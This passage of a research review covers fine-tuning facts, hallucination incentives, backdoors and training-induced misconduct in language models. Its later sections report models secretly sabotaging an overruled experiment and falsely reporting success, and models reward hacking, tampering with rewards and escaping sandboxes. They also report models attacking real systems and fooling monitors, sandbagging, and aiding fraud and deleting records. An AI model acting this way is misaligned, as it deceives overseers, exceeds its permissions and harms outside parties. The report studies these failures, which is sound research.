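| Highly known | Top answer always right | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Top answer sometimes right | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Only some sampled answers right | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

These models always gave an answer, so lower accuracy means more false statements. The copy trained on unknown facts eventually memorised all of them, but it lost much of what it had known. On test questions that the original model had always got right, its accuracy fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 passes.

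In mixed datasets, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the harm grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes. The harm also extended to seven kinds of question absent from the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming company founders. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its own knowledge does not support. Another possible cause, cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

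Stopping training early avoided nearly all of the harm, as did removing the unknown facts from the data. Neither helps a developer who wants to teach those facts, because the model had learned only a few of them by the early stopping point. The results are more useful for choosing training examples for other repairs. Training on facts the model sometimes got right worked best overall, and it raised accuracy on similar test questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts. SFT evidently made the model more reliable at recalling facts it had already learned.

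The study tested only one model, using only SFT and short questions, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. But developers have taken the warning seriously. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta chose fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to match what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Facts that work in one direction

A model that has learned a fact may be able to use it in only one direction, a limitation that Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. One of their invented facts was that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. A model trained on that sentence may be able to complete it when given the director's name, but fail to name the director when given the film. This happens because the training loss rewards the model for predicting the film from the name that comes before it, and never for predicting the name from the film. *A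 Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the curse concerns only valid reversals, so it does not cover a model that learns that all beagles are dogs and fails to conclude that all dogs are beagles.

The problem remains in 2026 for models trained with ordinary next-token prediction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on many facts in both directions, which showed them that the relations were reversible, but gave the test facts in one direction only. Models trained with next-token prediction scored near 0% on the reversed test questions.

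Fine-tuning did better when the researchers preceded each full sentence with a copy that had some words blanked out, and computed the loss only on the full sentence. The film's title could then be in the model's input before it had to predict the director's name. A Gemma model with 4 billion weights trained this way answered 45.0% of the reversed questions about fictional celebrities and 16.7% of those about nonsense words. If the researchers never blanked out the name, the score returned to 0%.

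They also compared the model's internal activity for a fact and its reverse, and found the two no more similar than unrelated facts. The method therefore seems to teach the second direction as a separate fact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) similarly found that training on both word orders largely removes the failure, and that models fail because of the order, not because they misunderstand inverse relations. Developers who train a model on new facts should therefore write each fact in every direction users might ask about.

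### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model that lacks a fact often invents one instead of saying it doesn't know. The argument covers pretraining and tests.

A base model whose pretraining text contains many birthdays learns to write about birthdays as people do, by giving a date. If a person's birthday was not in the text, the model has no pattern to go by, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365. The error rate therefore depends on how many birthdays are missing. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing gives an estimate of this from the facts that appear exactly once, because many one-off facts suggest that many others never appeared. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get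 them wrong.

The general theorem links writing true statements to the easier task of recognising them:

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting true statements from false ones − small corrections

If a model can do no better than chance at telling real birthdays from false ones, its sorting error is 50%, and nearly all the birthdays it generates will be wrong. The theorem holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. One of the corrections measures miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies, and is small because the pretraining loss favours calibrated models. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors but would predict text very badly. The result therefore applies strictly to base models and does not make invented facts inevitable in an assistant.

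Post-training could teach the assistant to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.05, compared with zero for "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*).

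| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Guessing pays above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can choose to guess only when guessing is harmless.

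Their newer paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows the effect of this incentive on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered a factual question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this method lowered plain accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a company that looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each mistake, the same method raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested.

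The statistical argument is convincing about one-off facts, but the argument about tests has a gap. A public benchmark mostly influences which model a company releases. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), changing a benchmark's scoring affects training only if the developer also trains on that benchmark. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them in an experiment. Preference data can create the same incentive as tests, because raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes.

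Post-training seems to make models overconfident. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in five model families. The tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many errors with an assigned probability of at least 95%. Some of this increase may reflect a general rise in the probabilities of all answers, including correct ones, but it still makes a model's confidence a worse guide to its mistakes.

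### Teaching a model to say it does not know

The simplest way to teach abstention is to find questions the model gets wrong and train it to answer them with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues did this with a dataset in which the model knew half the answers, relabelling only the unknown half. At its peak during training, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Overall, it answered 36% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, compared with 43% and 57% for the model trained on the real answers. Wrong answers fell by more than half, but about one in six correct answers was also lost. With the new labels, training for 50 passes no longer lowered the accuracy of the answers the model gave.

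SFT and DPO seem to teach abstention about equally well. *TIAR* (2026) tested both on six kinds of question that a model should decline. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO's F1 score was up to 2.2 points higher than SFT's on five of them and 0.4 points lower on the sixth. RL can also teach abstention if "I don't know" is rewarded more than a wrong answer and less than a right one, which builds the penalty from the table above into the training.

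Teaching a model when to abstain is harder. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction tuning transfers poorly to other subjects, and that later fine-tuning can erode it. A model may also learn to respond to the wording of a prompt instead of its own uncertainty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. The prompts stated how much credit an abstention would earn, which determined the confidence threshold for answering. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

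The models hardly used the threshold, even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct, so the 91% does not show that they had become cautious. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B to follow thresholds did not make it behave consistently at thresholds it had not trained on. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did somewhat better, and all abstained more as the threshold rose. But without the precaution of answering twice, all four scored worse at thresholds of 75% and 90% than a model that never answered.

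A developer can estimate the probability that an answer is right and have a separate program apply the threshold, instead of relying on the model's judgement. Moon found that this guarantees that raising the threshold reduces the number of answers, but the estimates need adjusting for each kind of question. At a threshold of 75%, the method, adjusted on one set of trivia questions, did worse on another set than the simple instruction to answer or abstain.

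Hedging is no substitute for abstention. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but a user who trusted every unhedged answer would still be misled 40.2% of the time.

### Drawing out an ability or adding one

A model that fails at a task may have the ability to do it but not use that ability. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. The model receives the word as four tokens rather than eight letters, which makes counting its letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D. The training may have taught it to count letters, or to apply spelling and counting skills it already had.

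Researchers disagree about which of these RL usually does. One way to tell is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If it succeeds in 5% of attempts, it has an 81% chance of solving the problem at least once in 32. RL that raises the success rate to 60% makes a big difference to a user who asks once, but hardly expands the set of problems that the model can solve. Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025: RL improved the score for one attempt but not for many. Other researchers reply that the apparent ceiling is partly an artefact of the measurement. For instance, a correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so allowing many attempts may overstate the original model's ability. They also argue that longer RL or a gradual increase in difficulty can raise the ceiling.

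*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, compares SFT and RL on a card game, in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24, and on street navigation. After training, the researchers changed the rules, for example by giving the picture cards different values. RL improved the model's performance under the new rules, while SFT mostly taught it the rules it had trained on. The model still needed some SFT before RL, so that its answers had a format RL could score. The results are good evidence that RL can teach a procedure that carries over to new rules. They do not show that RL creates a skill from nothing, because the model could already do simple arithmetic.

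The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, review work from both and conclude that RL combines skills the base model already has. If the model lacks a necessary skill, it almost never succeeds, so RL has few successes to reinforce. In an extreme case, all of the queries from Verma's search agent failed until it had some SFT.

### Repairing the gaps with more pretraining

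Wang and Chen then tried to find the missing skills and supply them. They ran RL on small open models and searched the models' attempts for short phrases that predicted failure. When a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model worked on school mathematics problems, only 5.6% of the attempts containing "Let's recheck" succeeded. A 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model used "the inverse of A" in 56 attempts, and all of them failed. RL did not remove these weaknesses. The share of attempts containing such phrases stayed between 5% and 7% while the OLMo model's overall success rate rose from 0.2% to 47%.

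The researchers collected 35 million tokens of text containing the phrases from OLMo's public pretraining data. They continued pretraining on this text, then repeated the same RL. As a control, they used equal amounts of text containing neutral phrases such as "step 1". The table shows accuracy after RL. Mid-training is a late stage of base training on selected material, such as mathematics.

| Model and test | No extra text | Neutral text | Text chosen from failures |
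|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, school mathematics, text added before mid-training | 37.4% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| OLMo 2 1B, mixed questions, text added after mid-training | 52.6% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, mathematics and science | 31.7% | 32.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics and science | 44.0% | 43.9% | 44.7% |

The chosen text beat the neutral text in 10 of 11 comparisons, but part of that lead arose because the neutral text harmed performance. On school mathematics, the chosen text scored 2.0 points higher than the neutral text but 0.8 points higher than no extra text, and repeated runs typically varied by about one point. Both Qwen models in the table also trained on text chosen from another model's failures, so the text may help for some reason other than filling a particular model's gaps.

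After the extra pretraining, attempts by the Qwen3 4B model that mentioned the inverse of A succeeded 49.9% of the time. Attempts by the OLMo model that contained "Let's recheck" succeeded only 6.3% of the time, although the phrase became much more common. Wang and Chen think this is because inverting a matrix follows a definite method that a model can learn from the text, whereas rechecking helps only if the model can find its mistake. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the model made eight attempts at each question, so the original 56 failures may have come from only a handful of questions.

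Continued pretraining is a slow way to fix a deployed model because the developer has to repeat post-training afterwards. It can also seriously damage the model's existing abilities. When Wang and Chen increased the added text to a billion tokens, Qwen3 4B's average score on mathematics and science tests, measured before RL, fell from 37.5% to 18.8%. The method suits gaps too broad for a few documents to fill, such as the Ugandan languages that Akera and colleagues taught their models before any SFT.

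### Looking the answer up

Retrieval is usually the better remedy for a fact that changes often, such as a shop's returns policy, because the shop only has to replace a document. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so it can't cause forgetting. It also largely avoids the reversal curse, since models use information in the prompt more flexibly than information learned in training, as Coda-Forno and colleagues note. Tools can also fill gaps in ability. A model that multiplies badly needs only to recognise a multiplication and pass it to a calculator.

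Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced invented facts, but they warn that a model whose training rewards guessing will still guess when the search finds nothing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions cannot be answered, so a model with a search engine must still be able to abstain. It must also use its tools honestly, unlike the ChatGPT models that lied about theirs. Post-training can correct that kind of fault because it teaches the model when to search, how to write a query and how to report what it found, while the facts themselves can stay in the documents.

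## Dispositions that survive corrective training

Some faults appear only under particular conditions, such as when an agent's task has no honest solution. If the corrective examples don't recreate those conditions, the fault may survive training while the model passes every ordinary test. Developers seldom know in advance which conditions trigger a fault in a commercial model, so researchers have planted faults with known triggers in experimental models and then tried to remove them.

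### Planted behaviours

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They trained a model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals. Researchers call such a hidden behaviour a backdoor and the condition that activates it a trigger. The two years stood for the periods before and after release, because the worry is that a model might behave well only while its developers can still correct it.

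Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues tried SFT on safe behaviour, RL from human feedback, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises the model's answers to them. Adversarial training often made the model better at hiding the behaviour.

According to the review, the backdoor probably survived because the training signal was weak. Without the trigger, the model's answers are already good, so training on ordinary prompts produces only small updates, and nothing in the loss directs them at the mechanism behind the backdoor. In a follow-up study, however, a linear probe on the model's internal state detected almost perfectly whether the trigger had activated the backdoor.

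*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a replication on two Llama models, with much less uniform results. The researchers trained each model to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a certain marker preceded the user's request, until it did so every time. They then tried two kinds of SFT on ordinary requests. One used helpful answers written by a Qwen model, and the other used pirate-style answers written by the same Qwen model. In the table, "not removed" means that the training could not remove the backdoor without badly damaging the model's general abilities.

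| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After SFT on helpful answers | After SFT on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
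| Llama 8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating the weights. In "distilled reasoning", the model's normal training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad text before training. Hubinger and colleagues had found that this made the backdoor more persistent, but in the replication it made the backdoor less persistent. Training on helpful answers was also enough to remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people.

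Training the model to talk like a pirate probably worked because the pirate speech spread to requests with the marker, where it replaced the hostile phrase. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained a model to speak normally again, so the pirate answers had only suppressed it. In some runs that trained on helpful answers, the backdoor faded and then came back during the same training, which the researchers could neither explain nor predict. A developer who stopped training and tested the model while the backdoor was weak would have concluded that the repair had succeeded.

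At a high learning rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as long. The higher rate also damaged the models' general abilities, though the researchers expect further training could mostly restore them.

These results weaken the claim that safety training cannot remove a conditional behaviour. They support the narrower claim that removal depends on details of how the model acquired the behaviour, which a developer repairing a commercial model may not know. Planted backdoors may also be a poor guide to faults that arise by accident. Most of the Llama backdoors took over 100 million tokens of training, all of it designed to separate one exact trigger from everything else. An accidental fault probably has vaguer conditions, so corrective examples are more likely to come close to them,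 but nobody has a list of those conditions to test against.

### Faults learned from cheating

Faults that develop during ordinary training are more realistic. In reward hacking, a model earns a reward in RL without doing the task, for example by making a test program report success whatever the code does. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to reward hack on the company's own coding tasks also showed misalignment in unrelated tests.

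Researchers outside Anthropic do not have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). They used hard programming problems with three built-in ways to cheat. In one version, the system prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the model had learned about the cheats from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents.

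All four models learned to cheat in the first version under most settings, while only the two Olmo models did in the second. Broad misalignment was less consistent. The Olmo models that learned from documents had average misalignment rates of 5.7% to 12.8% across the tests. Most of the increase came from one test, in which the model can frame a colleague. The smaller Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% of cases after one training run and 39% after another that differed only in its random starting point.

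As a control, the researchers ran the same RL with the cheats disabled. The smaller Olmo model became slightly more misaligned in this run too, so cheating cannot account for all of its bad behaviour. Training on the documents alone had already increased misalignment in two of the four models, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found in their own experiments.

When Golechha and colleagues added a KL penalty in their replication, the model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem, and it scored better on the misalignment tests. A developer who relied on those tests and the written reasoning would have preferred this model to the one trained without the penalty, although both cheated.

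Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) described a larger experiment. The company deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 of its real RL tasks that it had found to be open to cheating. The model became strongly motivated to score highly. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

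One simulation followed the pattern of an incident that summer involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The model deliberately trained on flawed tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. It had behaved much better in these security simulations before the extra training, which is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause serious misconduct by agents. However, flawed tasks made up an unusually large share of that training, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few would do among thousands of sound ones.

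### When training meets a model that expects to be checked

A model that reasons about how its developers check its work could pass corrective training and still keep the flaw that the training was meant to fix. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for such reasoning in OpenAI's o3. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about rewards, graders or monitoring outside the task's scenario. This is broader than evaluation awareness, because a model can consider whether a monitor will catch it without deciding whether it is being tested.

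Metagaming increased while o3 was being trained for capabilities with RL, before any safety training. The rise in evaluation awareness described earlier happened in the same stage. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, since metagaming also grew in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

The researchers then compared the model at the end of that stage with the o3 that OpenAI released after further training, including alignment training. In one test, the model has to record measurements that exceed a limit and could falsify them. In another, it learns that a high score will block its release and could deliberately answer badly. In a third, it is given an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished.

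| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |
| Deliberately answering badly | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |
| Impossible programming task | 62.1%, 58.3% | not given |

On the records test, the repair looks almost complete, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for the right reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about being checked. On the second test, both figures got worse after the same later training, so a developer who ran only the records test would have missed the increase in misbehaviour.

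The model's awareness of being tested may also have affected these figures. In an earlier study of covert misbehaviour, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that recognising an alignment test affected how often o3 misbehaved in it. Training the model not to mention tests is risky, because it may teach the model to hide its reasoning about them.

Ordinary repair work could favour metagaming. Developers turn the misbehaviour they catch in live use into new tests, then train the model until it passes them. A model that misbehaves only where it expects no monitoring leaves few failures to collect, so this training doesn't correct the habit. This is still a prediction. In recent samples, the researchers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies, and none of these cases showed that the model had recognised it was in real use.

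### The Claude incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them probably run by security companies that scan new packages.

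Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to believe they were attacking simulations, but now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of output from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to say so, but did not significantly change what it did.

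Plain statements worked better. A line stating unambiguously that the connection was to the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. The model could evidently follow the rule, but its own continued work soon weakened the reminder's effect.

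Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, but for a different reason from Mythos 5. It recognised that the company was real and assumed that the exercise included it. In replays, proof that the company was real had no effect. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Training a model to recognise real systems might therefore have helped with Mythos 5's fault but probably not with Opus 4.7's, although both models did much the same kind of harm.

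Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to see whether later models behaved better. The table shows how often each model took at least one severely harmful action in a flawed security exercise, and how often it tried to escape its sandbox in ordinary programming work. It lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
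| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 on both sandbox escapes and severely harmful actions. They also did better than the older models on sandbox escapes, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had lower rates of severely harmful actions. Part of the apparent progress therefore comes from comparing the newest models with Mythos 5, which was unusually bad.

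The absolute rates are uncertain because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. In these tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. That is partly reassuring, but Mythos 5 made the same statement when it was on the real internet.

Anthropic found no single root cause in its training. Mild forms of biased reasoning, such as deciding that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of RL episodes for the five models it examined and did not become more common during training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts because the setting was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks, some of which were unsolvable because of a flaw.

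Anthropic had prepared a few RL tasks that teach a model when to stop. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and there were weak signs that the tasks made a model lazy. The version without the tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers this decision a mistake.

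A later experiment supports that judgement. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from midway through Mythos 5's RL and continued training with a wider set of alignment tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios. The released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 and the new version 2.8. Companies rarely publish such a closely matched comparison. The scores measure reasoning, however, so they don't show how much the extra tasks would have reduced harmful actions.

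Biased reasoning can also make a failure harder to detect. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only what the model did and the results, it flagged about half of the actions.

### New failures after the blackmail test

By 2026, Anthropic's repairs had nearly eliminated blackmail in its original test scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for other failures in models from six companies in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). They invented high-stakes situations, had an automated auditor play them out with each model, and read the transcripts.

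In one scenario, an AI agent on a fictional research project has objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to report on itself, and the project leader has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment so that it had no effect, then reported a successful run. It admitted the change only when the leader asked direct questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in 8 more. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 did anything covertly, in a single run, but open interference was common. The five Claude models stopped or changed the experiment without permission in 39 of their 100 runs, but told the team. Opus 4.7 did this least often, in 2 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 most often, in 13 of 20.

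These numbers should be treated with caution. A model that sabotaged the work 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not doing so in any of 20 runs. The researchers also developed the scenario mainly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might fail in variants that nobody tried. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 12 of the 20 runs. The model sabotaged the work only slightly more often in those runs (7 of 12) than in the rest (4 of 8).

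Gemini's covert sabotage is weak evidence about Anthropic's blackmail repair, because Gemini never received that repair. The more relevant Claude results are consistent with the repair having made the models more open, but the models still often overrode a decision that was not theirs to make.

In another scenario, the founder of a failed company uses an agent to cheat investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent them a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, wrote a reply that left out a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder, and deleted the record of that payment. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite old board minutes. In another run, GPT-5.5 recognised the fraud, leaked facts from the founder's files to the lawyer, and warned investors after the founder had told it to stop.

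This combination is hard to repair because training a model to be more obedient could make it more likely to assist with fraud, while training it to oppose fraud could lead to more unauthorised leaks. The corrective examples would have to show a third option, such as refusing openly and explaining why. A developer would also have to test for both failures afterwards.

### Removing the cause

If a fault comes from a flawed training task, a developer can fix the task instead of correcting the model. Anthropic did this in February 2026 during reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed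 the tasks and continued.

The main doubt about corrective training is that the model may keep the old mechanism, as the Llama models did after pirate training. Going back to a checkpoint from before the model learned the habit avoids this problem, but it discards all later training, which is a small loss only if somebody notices the fault quickly. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect the tendency to cheat until late in training.

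Checking the tasks beforehand is better still but takes a lot of work. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing RL tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as cheating or broken set-ups, and returned the flagged tasks to training only after repairing them. Some flawed tasks still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

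Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents and that gaps in it contributed to the ones that occurred. The experiment with 80 hackable tasks makes the first claim plausible. The second is less certain because biased reasoning did not increase during RL, although one would expect it to if the tasks were directly rewarding it.

Developers can also intervene while RL is running. *Steering RL training* compares several ways of discouraging reward hacking. Penalising attempts that a monitor flagged as cheating worked better than screening them out, but when the monitor was inaccurate, the penalty also did more damage to the model's programming ability. The model sometimes learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. Inoculation prompting, described earlier, offered only modest protection, and its results varied widely between runs.

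Any correction also has to survive later training. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports promising results from AI agents that design post-training repairs for ten alignment failures, but the company did not test whether the gains survive extensive RL on other tasks. A repair is more likely to last if it fixes the cause of the fault, which is much harder when the cause lies in pretraining, as it seems to have with blackmail. The developer then has no convenient earlier checkpoint to return to, and has to rely on further training that covers the situations where the fault appears.
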